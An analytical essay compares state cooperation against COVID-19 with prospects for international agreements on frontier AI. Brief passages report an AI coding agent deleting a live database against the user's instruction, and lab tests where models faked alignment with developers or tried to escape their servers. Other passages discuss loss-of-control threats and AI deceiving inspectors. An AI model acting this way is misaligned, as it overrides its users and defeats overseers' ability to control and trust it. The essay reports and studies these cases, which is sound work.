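# Pandemics and Advanced AI Compared as Problems of International Cooperation

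## How cooperation against COVID-19 failed, and the explanations on offer

COVID-19, the respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan at the start of 2020. By July, countries had declared about 13 million cases and nearly 600,000 deaths (Norrlöf 2020, *Is COVID-19 the end of US hegemony?*). Governments had strong reasons to fight the disease together, but for much of 2020 and 2021 they did not. Scholars of international relations have since treated the episode as a case study in cooperation problems, situations in which states would gain from acting together but have reasons not to.

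Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also raises cooperation problems, because a model can cause harm outside the country where it was built. The comparison with the pandemic is imperfect, since many governments want advanced AI for economic growth and military strength, while none wanted the virus. Private companies also build most of this AI. If states could not cooperate against the virus, they may find it even harder to cooperate on AI.

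Scholars disagree about why states failed to cooperate against COVID-19 in 2020, and whether to expect them to do worse with advanced AI depends on the reason. The failure may have a great deal of bearing on AI if it came from the ordinary habits of states, but little if it came from the peculiarities of infectious disease.

### What broke down and what worked

The fullest study of the failure as a cooperation problem is *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), by the political scientist Jennifer Welsh. Welsh places relations between states on a scale with four levels. The lowest is competition, in which each government looks after its own population at the expense of others. The second is policy diffusion, in which governments copy measures that seem to work elsewhere. The third is coordination, in which they agree on a common rule or standard. The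 highest is cooperation, which means reciprocal commitments and policies that fit together. In the first six months of the pandemic there was a lot of competition and policy diffusion, but very little coordination or cooperation.

The competition was mostly over supplies. *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis* (Johnson 2020) records that about 80 countries restricted exports of essential medical goods and about 160 banned foreign travellers, both against the advice of the World Health Organization (WHO). France and Germany were among those that stopped exports, and the US government tried to secure exclusive access to a vaccine still in development. When vaccines arrived, the states that could make or buy them supplied their own populations first.

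China delayed releasing its data on transmission between people, and an independent panel set up by the WHO's member states criticised the WHO for being slow to declare an emergency. The WHO's first guidance on masks and travel turned out to be wrong for this virus, and the organisation lost credibility when it had to reverse that guidance.

The usual forums for a crisis did not help much either. The UN Security Council took months to pass a resolution on the pandemic because China and the United States could not agree on whether the text should mention the WHO. Welsh recounts that when ministers of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met online on 25 March 2020, they issued no final communiqué and reportedly could not agree on a name for the disease. Leaders of the larger G20 pledged to inject $5 trillion into the world economy and to support the WHO, but they did not call for an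 end to the export bans, which some G20 members had imposed themselves.

Scientists and companies cooperated better than governments did. Researchers shared data and genetic sequences quickly, and vaccine developers worked across borders and sectors, as Pfizer did with the German firm BioNTech and AstraZeneca with the University of Oxford. Drug regulators in the European Union, the United States and Canada exchanged data while they reviewed the vaccines, which shortened the process without lowering the standard. The WHO hosted a joint programme for tests, treatments and vaccines. Its vaccine arm, COVAX, bought doses on behalf of rich and poor countries together but delivered far fewer than planned. Much of this success needed no agreement between governments, and where governments did take part, as in the joint reviews, they gave up little. Welsh therefore attributes the failure to politics,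 arguing that scientists coordinated well enough but governments did not make and keep commitments to one another.

### The recurrent cooperation problems

Welsh classifies this failure using a typology from Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who studies the design of international agreements. The typology lists problems that recur when states try to cooperate on any subject. A problem can occur alone, but usually several occur at once.

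The best-known explanation is the enforcement problem, which arises with public goods. *Crucial and fragile* (2024) applies the economist Paul Samuelson's definition of a public good to global health. Under this definition, one person's use of the good does not diminish it, and nobody can keep others from using it. Clean air is the standard example. People can breathe it without paying towards it, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. If enough people free ride in this way, there is too little of the good for everyone.

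The table below gives the whole list. The international examples are Welsh's.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Everyday example | Example between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Each party does better by leaving the cost to the rest | Housemates all want a clean kitchen, and each waits for someone else to clean it | Every state wants clean air and would rather that others paid for it |
| Commitment | A party makes a promise that it will later have reason to break | A landlord promises a steady rent, then raises it once the tenant has paid for a new bathroom | A government welcomes a foreign investor and later finds it profitable to nationalise the investment |
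| Distribution | The parties disagree over who bears the costs and who gets the benefits | Friends rent a holiday house and quarrel over the large bedroom | Trading partners dispute which tariffs to cut, and how fast |
| Coordination | Everyone must settle on the same option, and a mismatch is costly | Drivers must all keep to the same side of the road | Airlines and airports need one set of traffic rules |
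| Uncertainty about behaviour | Nobody can tell whether the others are keeping to the agreement | Neighbours agree to save water in a drought but cannot see into one another's gardens | A state can hide chemical weapons production in a pharmaceutical plant |
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | Nobody knows how large the harm or benefit is, and so what cooperation is worth | Two families share the cost of a well before they know whether there is water | Rivals divide a territory without knowing what its oil will be worth |
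| Norm exportation | One party wants to spread its standards to others, who resist them or struggle to adopt them | A parent tries to persuade other families to ban phones at dinner | Liberal democracies join a human rights treaty mainly to change how other states behave |

These distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem can be useless against another. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union would have preferred no arms control treaty to one without verification, meaning a way to check that the other side was complying. The problem was uncertainty about behaviour, and monitoring made agreement possible. Protecting the ozone layer raised a distribution problem. It required the participation of large developing countries, which used their bargaining power to obtain a fund to reimburse their costs. More inspectors would not have persuaded them to join. Likewise,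 a penalty for non-compliance does little to help a state that cannot afford to comply.

### Why Welsh ranks distribution above free riding

Most discussion of pandemics as a cooperation problem starts with free riding. *Addressing COVID-19 during times of competitive politics and failed institutions* (2021) gives the usual version. Every country benefits when infections fall worldwide, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others, and the world does too little. This argument assumes that an outbreak in any country endangers all the others, a premise that *The Corona-Pandemic* (2020), a game-theoretic analysis, states explicitly. If that is right, the main task is to make every state contribute.

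Welsh thinks the premise is weaker than it looks. One example is disease surveillance, the early-warning system that rich countries have long wanted most. Poor countries receive the same alerts and pay less for them, which is technically free riding. But a health ministry can do little with an alert if it lacks the laboratories, staff and drugs to act on it, so these countries do not get the benefit they want. Their free riding also does little harm to rich countries.

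With climate change, one country's extra emissions can cancel another's cuts, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted. Weak health systems in poor countries do not undo rich countries' efforts in the same way, and Welsh gives three reasons. First, serious outbreaks can begin anywhere, including in rich and capable states. Second, many outbreaks in poor countries involve pathogens, such as Ebola, that would not cause a crisis of the same scale in rich ones. Third, rich countries with good information can protect themselves by closing borders and buying up vaccines, whatever happens elsewhere.

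Norrlöf had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. She describes the pandemic as a public bad, the harmful counterpart of a public good. A state cannot exclude itself from climate change, but it can partly exclude itself from a virus by closing its borders. Norrlöf therefore argues that states have no opportunity to free ride on one another's public health. They can free ride only on the economic restraint of others, by keeping their shops and factories open while competitors lock down.

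Taken literally, this claim goes too far. Closing borders protects a country only if it does so before the virus arrives, and most countries acted too late. Welsh notes that the strategy could work when a government carried it out quickly and completely, though at a high economic cost and for an uncertain period. For her argument, it is enough that powerful governments believed they could look after themselves and acted on that belief, despite the slogan that no one is safe until everyone is safe.

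In place of free riding, Welsh identifies three main problems and ranks them.

The first explanation is that the burdens and benefits of cooperation were unevenly distributed between rich and poor countries. The International Health Regulations (IHR), revised in 2005, are binding rules that oblige states to detect outbreaks and report them to the WHO. The revision required every state to build up national capacity for surveillance and response. This was a heavy demand on poor countries, and the rules gave them a five-year grace period but no money. Help came later through voluntary schemes and fell far short of the need. Rich countries thus got a system designed for early warning, which they valued, while poor countries took on duties and got little of what they had asked for, such as funds and access to vaccines. When states began to discuss a new pandemic agreement in 2021, developing countries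 again feared they would be given more obligations without the means to meet them.

The next explanation is that states did not keep their commitments. They routinely broke earlier versions of the IHR without withdrawing from them, and many never built the capacities that the 2005 version requires. Welsh attributes much of this second failure to distribution, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Strictly defined, a commitment problem arises when a government signs a rule and later finds it profitable to cheat, not when it lacks the money to comply. Welsh is unsure that commitment was a problem in the opening weeks of the pandemic, since China did answer the WHO's request to verify the Wuhan outbreak and the rules did not oblige it to share genetic sequences.

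Uncertainty about states' behaviour ranks third among the explanations. A state that reports an outbreak honestly may face travel bans and lost trade, so it has a motive to under-report, and other states know this. The 2005 rules are meant to counter this by giving the WHO's director-general stronger powers, including the power to declare an emergency over a state's objections, but a director-general may not use them.

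Welsh finds the remaining problems less serious. The IHR had handled coordination fairly well, and the difficulty in 2020 was more the content of the WHO's advice than the lack of a common rule. The rules also did not depend on exporting contested values, although demands for openness or health equity could still provoke resistance. Nobody knew which pathogen would come next, but states had accepted that uncertainty as a reason for broad rules, and the 2005 IHR covered any disease event of international concern, known or unknown.

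Welsh's ranking is an informed judgement, not a test result. Welsh drew it from the research literature and from expert meetings in early 2021, which concentrated on early warning and on stopping outbreaks from becoming pandemics. The ranking is most convincing for that stage. Free riding may well matter more in other parts of the problem, such as the funding of vaccine research. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* (2026) predicts that states will invest too little there because they count on others to pay. But the review also gives much weight to inequalities of power, money and manufacturing capacity, so it partly agrees with Welsh.

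### Johnson's three patterns

Tana Johnson, another political scientist, wrote during the first year of the pandemic and found very little in it that was new. She starts with Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, who popularised the phrase "problems without passports" for threats that cross borders. Annan advised governments to handle these threats through international organisations, seek long-term collective solutions and defer to experts. In 2020 governments did largely the opposite, and Johnson explains each departure from his advice with an existing body of research.

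Governments blamed the WHO. More than 100 countries backed a call for an inquiry into its response, and the United States announced that it would stop funding the organisation. Johnson connects this to a dilemma in designing any international organisation. An organisation looks unaccountable if member states have little control over its staff, but giving them a lot of control lets powerful members pressure it. The WHO was caught between two powerful members and was always likely to anger one of them.

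Governments also put narrow or short-term interests first. Johnson explains this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Players who expect to meet repeatedly can still cooperate, because each can respond to a defection by defecting in a later round. States can take a still longer view if they delegate tasks to an international body, or if they have dealt with one another for so long that cooperation has become a habit. When these conditions break down, states begin to doubt that there will be a next round and return to pursuing short-term interests. Johnson thinks this had happened by 2020, after years of financial crises, populist unrest and American weariness with leading.

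The third pattern was a split over expertise, with New Zealand and South Korea readily following public health specialists' advice while Brazil and Russia resisted it. Experts had to revise their recommendations as evidence came in, which is good science but looked like confusion to many people. They also faced what a German virologist called the prevention paradox: where measures kept hospitals half-empty, the public noticed only the closed shops.

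Johnson links these patterns to the absence of "resolute leadership" strong enough to overcome these common aversions. She expects the patterns to reappear in the next global crisis, whatever its subject, unless such leadership returns. If she is right, the prospects for cooperation on AI are discouraging, since her account does not depend on the harm being a disease. But she concedes that her field explains little about why leadership fades, and without that explanation it is hard to predict when the patterns will hold.

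### Other explanations

Four other explanations recur in this literature. They overlap with one another and with Welsh's and Johnson's accounts, and a reader can accept several at once.

- Great-power rivalry: the United States and China subordinated the response to their contest with each other. Welsh points out that donated vaccines tended to go where the donors had strategic interests and did not match the countries with the most cases.
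- Absent leadership: in a crisis, theorists expect the dominant state to organise the others and to bear extra costs. Norrlöf argues that the United States largely abdicated this role in 2020, except in finance, where its central bank acted as lender of last resort to the world.
- Weak institutions: the WHO depends on its member states for money and information, and the IHR let governments go beyond its recommendations on trade and travel. Its resources were never adequate for a surveillance system that would cover rich countries as well as poor ones.
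- Populism and blame: leaders who had campaigned against elites and foreign bodies had little reason to defer to either. An international organisation also made a convenient culprit for failures at home.

### What frontier AI is, who builds it and what people fear

General-purpose AI models learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then perform many kinds of task, such as writing computer code, answering scientific questions or operating software. The frontier is whatever the best of them can do at the time, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report with Chinese and British co-leads, sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. Its definition also includes systems that developers build on top of the models, such as AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement.

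Industry produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), with 59 notable models coming from the United States and 35 from China. A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading AI chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A disease can spread naturally without investment or a comparable concentration of builders.

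The feared harms from AI include misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse is the most familiar. Criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In an accident in July 2025, an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them, would be far worse. Qiao and colleagues find that misuse and failures in critical systems already do real damage, but that the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

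The remaining fear is military instability, in which AI in weapons, intelligence or command systems makes a war between rivals more likely or harder to stop. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that military uses carry serious risks, but they assess only civilian applications.

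## The view that AI is the harder problem

Many people who worry about advanced AI took the pandemic as a bad omen. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. COVID-19 should have been a fairly easy case. Governments knew about pandemics, they could see the harm within weeks, and none of them wanted it.
2. States mostly failed to cooperate anyway.
3. Advanced AI lacks these advantages. It is unfamiliar, its worst dangers have not yet appeared, and many governments and companies want it.
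4. Cooperation on AI will therefore probably go worse.

The record of 2020 and 2021 supports the second premise reasonably well. The dispute is over how easy a cooperation problem COVID-19 was, and whether failure to cooperate on it predicts failure to cooperate on AI.

### Krakovna's three tests

The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna gave an early version of the argument in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), a blog post that she labelled "fairly speculative". In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world over years rather than all at once. Krakovna uses the definition of another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff is supposed to give people time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious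 problem. Krakovna argues that the pandemic gave governments the same three opportunities and that most governments did not take them.

Governments learned some lessons from SARS, an earlier and less widespread coronavirus disease, but people without symptoms could pass on the new virus, and many of those lessons did not transfer. Krakovna expects a similar difficulty with AI, since precautions that work on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones. In a later review of the post, she added cases where governments ignored lessons from the same pandemic. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant, partly to avoid "cancelling Christmas". Britain and Canada also banned some travel to keep out the Omicron variant when it was already spreading at home.

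Western governments had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China. Most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing, although these steps were cheap and experts had warned of such an outbreak for years. Krakovna sees little reason to expect governments to handle a less tangible danger better if they neglect cheap precautions against one they recognise.

Agreement that the virus was dangerous also came late. In March 2020 people were still dismissing it as no worse than flu, so a government that acted in time risked looking hysterical. Krakovna sees the same pattern in debates about AI, where those who dismiss the danger seem prudent and those who want early action seem panicked. People may also keep redefining "real AI" to exclude whatever already exists, in which case consensus might come too late to be useful.

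She concluded that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one. She found some hope in the response to Omicron, which was generally faster than the response to the original virus. Smaller AI disasters might likewise give governments practice, at least for later disasters of a similar kind. When a reader asked how much the pandemic had changed her view of AI risk, she called it a minor update.

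The three tests measure the competence of governments more than their willingness to cooperate. The two are connected, because a government that does not recognise a danger will give up nothing in negotiations to avert it. But a government can do well on all three tests without helping other countries, and can even ban exports of masks.

### Politics and risky pathogen research

Krakovna allowed that institutions might improve. One reader of the post doubted this, predicting that AI risk would become politicised and that dangerous AI systems would easily find human allies to obstruct an effective response. Better institutions would then require large reforms of democratic politics. The reader added that political dysfunction is a well-known problem, so someone would already have applied any easy fix.

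The pandemic partly supports this prediction, because attitudes to masks and expert advice quickly became political. But politics can also produce a very strong response to a limited event. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the example of the September 11 attacks. The United States responded in part by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. If enough politicians were already prepared, they might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

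Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a warning event, a harmful but limited incident that shows a larger danger is real, to make governments restrain AI by itself. Their main evidence comes from gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more infectious or more harmful, often to learn how it might evolve. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but by 2022 some AI safety advocates were arguing that the mere possibility should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments worldwide. Few scientists do this work, much of it depends on public money, and no large industry profits from it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. These advocates concluded that if governments could not agree on the easier ban after a pandemic that killed millions, they would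 not restrain AI after a warning event.

In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that gain-of-function research continued "largely unfettered" around the world, though they noted that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function work, such as experiments that could seriously harm society by making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The prohibition does not cover laboratories with only private funding, and the policy acknowledges that a complete stop would need new legislation.

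The new policy weakens the claim that governments did nothing, although it came more than six years after the outbreak. It is much weaker evidence of cooperation between governments than of action by one. The US government encourages other countries to end the research but has no agreement with them to do so, and its policy also stops American funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern".

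The ban was also a harder choice than the argument assumes. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, 2026). Scientists who think the research saves lives have a reason to resist a ban, even if little money is at stake.

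### How much one case can show

Critics of the 2022 argument pointed out that it rests on a single case. Governments are large, uneven organisations that sometimes fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. Many states had stronger reasons to want nuclear weapons than anyone has to want a modified virus, yet few acquired them. Critics also cited as successes the repair of the Year 2000 computer bug, the tracking of asteroids, and an American programme to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War.

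Defenders of the argument answered that AI is harder than any of these, because at least one government would have to perform better than any government had before. They argued that the aftermath of COVID-19 was a chance to find out whether determined reformers could achieve this, and that few tests so similar to AI were likely to come in time. This is a fair reason to study the pandemic carefully, but a shortage of other evidence does not make a single case more reliable.

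The successes are also less encouraging than they look. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and they had enough influence over their allies to limit it. Other bans held because few states badly wanted what was banned. Chemical weapons were of limited use in modern warfare, and manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. AI is useful and profitable, so a ban on it would not have these advantages.

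A related exchange in 2022 began with the more hopeful observation that some countries had handled COVID-19 much better than others, perhaps because a capable adviser was in place when politicians began to panic. A sceptic replied with a list of ways AI would be harder, and others disputed parts of the list.

| | COVID-19 | Advanced AI | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the danger | People can picture how an infection spreads and how a mask helps | It is hard to picture how an AI system would cause a catastrophe | Many policymakers misunderstood exponential growth, some of them for a year |
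| Past experience | Countries had lived through SARS and other epidemics | Nobody has faced a comparable danger | Many lessons from SARS did not transfer |
| Countermeasures | Good masks and closed borders are relatively cheap | Comparable protection would cost far more | Closing borders also did great economic damage |
| The opponent | A virus cannot plan | A capable AI system could anticipate a response and resist it | This applies only to systems that can plan and evade control |
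| Divisive issues | People argued over restrictions and vaccines | They would also argue over who controls AI, what values it should have and whether it has rights | AI could threaten states themselves, which might unite them |

The most distinctive item on the list is the possibility of an opponent that plans. A virus can evolve, but it cannot choose to behave differently during an inspection to avoid restrictions. Yudkowsky and Soares cite laboratory tests in which AI models faked agreement with their developers' aims or tried to escape from the servers that hosted them. They acknowledge that the models did this in contrived settings and only some of the time. The tests still weaken the comparison with a virus, because inspectors checking a developer's compliance with an agreement might have to detect deception by the AI system itself.

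The reply about threats to the state also deserves some weight. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but it rarely endangered a government's hold on power, and in some countries it increased the government's power. Leaders might cooperate more readily against something that threatened to displace them.

### What stands in the way in 2026

The pessimists of 2020 and 2022 could only guess how governments would treat advanced AI, but more recent writers can examine actual negotiations. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, names four structural barriers to an international agreement.

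They call the first obstacle geopolitical deadlock. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, so it gains little from one. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential training methods or to model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Smaller countries depend on one or the other for technology, and many would rather secure access to AI than press for strict rules.

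International institutions are weak as well. The UN cannot overrule its members, and because it seeks consensus, it tends to produce the least demanding text that everyone will accept. The United States has weakened the system further by withdrawing from the WHO and other bodies.

Governments are also at a disadvantage against the companies they would have to regulate. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI safety institute, which Chatham House estimates is less than major AI developers spend in a week. Regulators mostly lack the computing power and staff to test the leading models independently and often rely on what developers choose to tell them.

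The last barrier is "knowledge collapse", a decline in the shared ability to establish facts and settle disputes about evidence. Trust in scientific institutions has fallen, and companies control most of the technical testing of their own models. Governments will struggle to agree on limits for AI systems if they cannot agree on what those systems can do.

Chatham House blames much the same weaknesses for the poor response to COVID-19, along with disputes over the origin of the virus. But it does not consider cooperation on AI hopeless, because a serious enough AI crisis might make governments act.

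In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, reaches a similar view without relying on COVID-19. Leicht considers preventive agreements nearly impossible because the main powers have little incentive to sign, governments disagree about how important AI is, and their opinions will change during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. The EU's AI Act, for example, began as technical consumer regulation and almost failed when AI became politically prominent halfway through. Leicht also rejects the assumption that some bargain would satisfy everyone if diplomats could find it. The pandemic alone does not support that much pessimism, since in 2020 states plausibly had such a bargain available and missed it.

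Governments have already responded separately to an AI problem on which cooperation should have been easier, because they broadly agreed that sexualised images of children were wrong. In December 2025 the chatbot Grok, made by xAI, began to produce thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) describes how Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain opened an investigation and French authorities raided the offices of the social network X. xAI then blocked the images only in places where they were illegal.

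Just Security attributes the failure more to missing infrastructure than to a lack of political will, because regulators had no channel for acting together quickly. If that is right, the failure is easier to repair than the pessimists suggest, since states could set up a system for notifying one another of incidents without first settling their rivalry.

Even a much worse incident might not prompt an adequate response. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), a warning event would have to, among other things, come early enough, shock people, appear to be the work of AI and turn people against further development. A pandemic that someone created with AI would certainly shock people. But investigators might never discover that AI had helped, and the public might want more AI in medicine as a result. The post calls it "quite plausible" that no warning event will produce an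 adequate response.

Some people who hold this view still support treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the scale of AI training, with checks on the chips developers use. It says the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

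### Whether failure on the easier task predicts failure on the harder one

Even if AI is the harder problem, the failure to cooperate against COVID-19 predicts failure on AI only if the same causes operate in both. A runner who abandons a five-kilometre race because of a lost shoe might still finish a marathon.

Several of the proposed explanations for the failure of cooperation in 2020 also apply to AI. Johnson's explanations, such as distrust of international organisations and a preference for short-term interests, have nothing to do with viruses. Chatham House describes disputed expertise and weak institutions in its accounts of both the pandemic and AI. To the extent that these problems caused the failure in 2020, the pessimists have a good case.

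Welsh's leading explanation, the uneven split of burdens between rich and poor countries, applies less easily to AI. Limits on frontier AI would fall mainly on the United States, China and a few very rich companies, and lack of money would not stop them from complying. As with pandemics, some rich states may believe that they can protect themselves, though they would need a different kind of defence against dangerous AI.

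COVID-19 was the easier problem in that governments had a stronger motive to act, but the response was harder to carry out because almost every government had to act within weeks and change the daily behaviour of its whole population. An agreement on frontier AI might need only a few governments and developers to act, and they might have more time. The pandemic is therefore better evidence about whether governments will heed a disputed warning than about whether a small group of them could enforce an agreement once they wanted one.

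## The view that AI could be the easier problem

States could do better on frontier AI than on outbreak control, even though AI is less familiar and more profitable, if an AI agreement needs fewer parties and gives them longer to act. AI might also threaten governments more directly than a disease does, and rival states have restrained dangerous technologies before. Different writers make these four arguments, mostly separately, and some are stronger than others.

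### Fewer parties

An outbreak can start anywhere, so a surveillance system with gaps may miss one that becomes a pandemic. Building a frontier AI model, by contrast, requires access to a vast number of specialised chips, which few developers have.

Countries also have less reason to cheat when fewer of them are party to an agreement. Suppose that a country gains 10 units by breaking an agreement but does 100 units of harm, which all the parties share equally. With two parties, the cheater suffers 50 units of harm and ends up worse off. With 200, it suffers half a unit and ends up 9.5 units better off. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, traces this logic to the economist Thomas Schelling. But if the gain were 60 units, cheating would be tempting even with only two parties.

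*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, argues that rivals cooperate more easily when they share a large stake. A pause between the two leading AI powers would involve few players and a large stake. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also keeps the number of parties low. Its governing council starts with only the United States and China so that it can respond quickly.

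AI computing power is concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as its American competitor Nvidia. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) both describe a supply chain that is even more concentrated.

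| Step | Who controls it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier | MacroPolo |
| Manufacture of the chips | TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips | Stanford HAI |
| High-speed memory for the chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers | Epoch AI |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90 per cent of that memory, by value, in 2025 | Epoch AI |
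| Ownership of the finished chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024 | Epoch AI |

The developers control less of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, about 0.6 million. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), although their share is likely to grow. An agreement with these developers alone would probably not cover most AI chips.

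The main objection is that other developers soon catch up with the frontier. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two such models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The better one performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on a broader index of capabilities.

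Smugglers also move chips across borders. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warned that arms control is harder to sustain when more actors can obtain the technology.

Despite these facts, a small group of countries could plausibly limit how capable the best AI becomes, which matters most for preventing loss of control. Only a few developers can advance the most capable AI, and those behind them learn a lot from their work. In Gan's illustrative model, a country six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. A pause by the leaders would therefore slow the followers too. But stopping criminals from misusing models that anyone can already download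 might require cooperation from almost as many countries as disease surveillance does.

### A threat to governments themselves

Leaders who believed that advanced AI could remove them from power might accept restrictions that they would never have accepted for public health.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an American company, working with the US government, builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the Americans will use it to develop superintelligence and threatens war if the work continues. To avoid a war that might turn nuclear, the two governments agree that China may check that American development is moving slowly. In return for its restraint, China might get access to older American models or a share of the economic benefits.

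In this story, fear produces an agreement, but China fears the United States and its AI, not an AI system that nobody controls. If both governments expect to lose control of advanced AI, neither gains by building it first. But racing ahead or sabotaging the rival may be the safest course if each mainly fears the other's AI. In a pandemic, by contrast, governments had no reason to want a more dangerous virus than their neighbours had.

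Some strategists think that even this kind of fear could restrain both sides. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It adapts the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack if both expected to be destroyed. Each country would be able to attack the other's essential AI infrastructure, which could deter both from trying to dominate through superintelligence. This might produce restraint without much trust, but each government would have to judge how close its rival was to superintelligence, and a mistake could start a conflict.

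Self-preservation is a powerful motive, but it favours cooperation only when governments see the danger as shared. COVID-19 was a shared danger, but it gave them too weak a motive to cooperate. AI could give them a much stronger motive to protect themselves and still divide them if they do not see its dangers as shared.

### Time and prevention

In 2020 the AI researcher Rohin Shah replied to Krakovna's comparison between the pandemic and a slow AI takeoff. He agreed that governments could have handled the virus better but gave three reasons why AI might turn out differently.

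Shah first said he expected fewer new problems from AI than from COVID-19. In an earlier epidemic, a country short of masks could buy them from places without the disease, but in 2020 everyone needed masks at once. He thought the underlying causes of misbehaviour would be much the same in weak AI systems as in powerful ones, even if the effects became far worse. Another participant found this astonishing, given that nobody has ever dealt with powerful AI. Shah explained that he was comparing COVID-19 with the situation perhaps two years before AI reached a point of no return, when people would know more than they did in 2020.

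Shah changed his mind on one point after hearing the objection that governments had failed at many pandemic tasks that experts already understood, so the new problems could not explain the failure. He kept his other two points, but the concession means that experience with weaker AI systems may not help much if governments do not act on what they learn.

Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus that spread exponentially, but Shah thought it would be more than fast enough for a slow AI takeoff, in which governments would have several years to decide. He acknowledged, however, that without an obvious crisis, governments might never act with urgency.

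Critics answered that governments had already had years to prepare for a pandemic. Most Western countries had neglected basic precautions despite the warnings from swine flu, bird flu and Ebola. Krakovna thought that a slow takeoff was better compared to governments' readiness before 2020, and that their rushed response in 2020 was more like a takeoff lasting months.

By 2026 it was also unclear how much time governments would have. In April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. If open-weight models continue to catch up with closed ones within four to seven months, governments will have less than a year from when a dangerous capability first appears to when it spreads. International negotiations rarely move that fast. In 1991 states asked experts to study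 ways of verifying the ban on biological weapons, and ten years later the United States rejected the resulting protocol.

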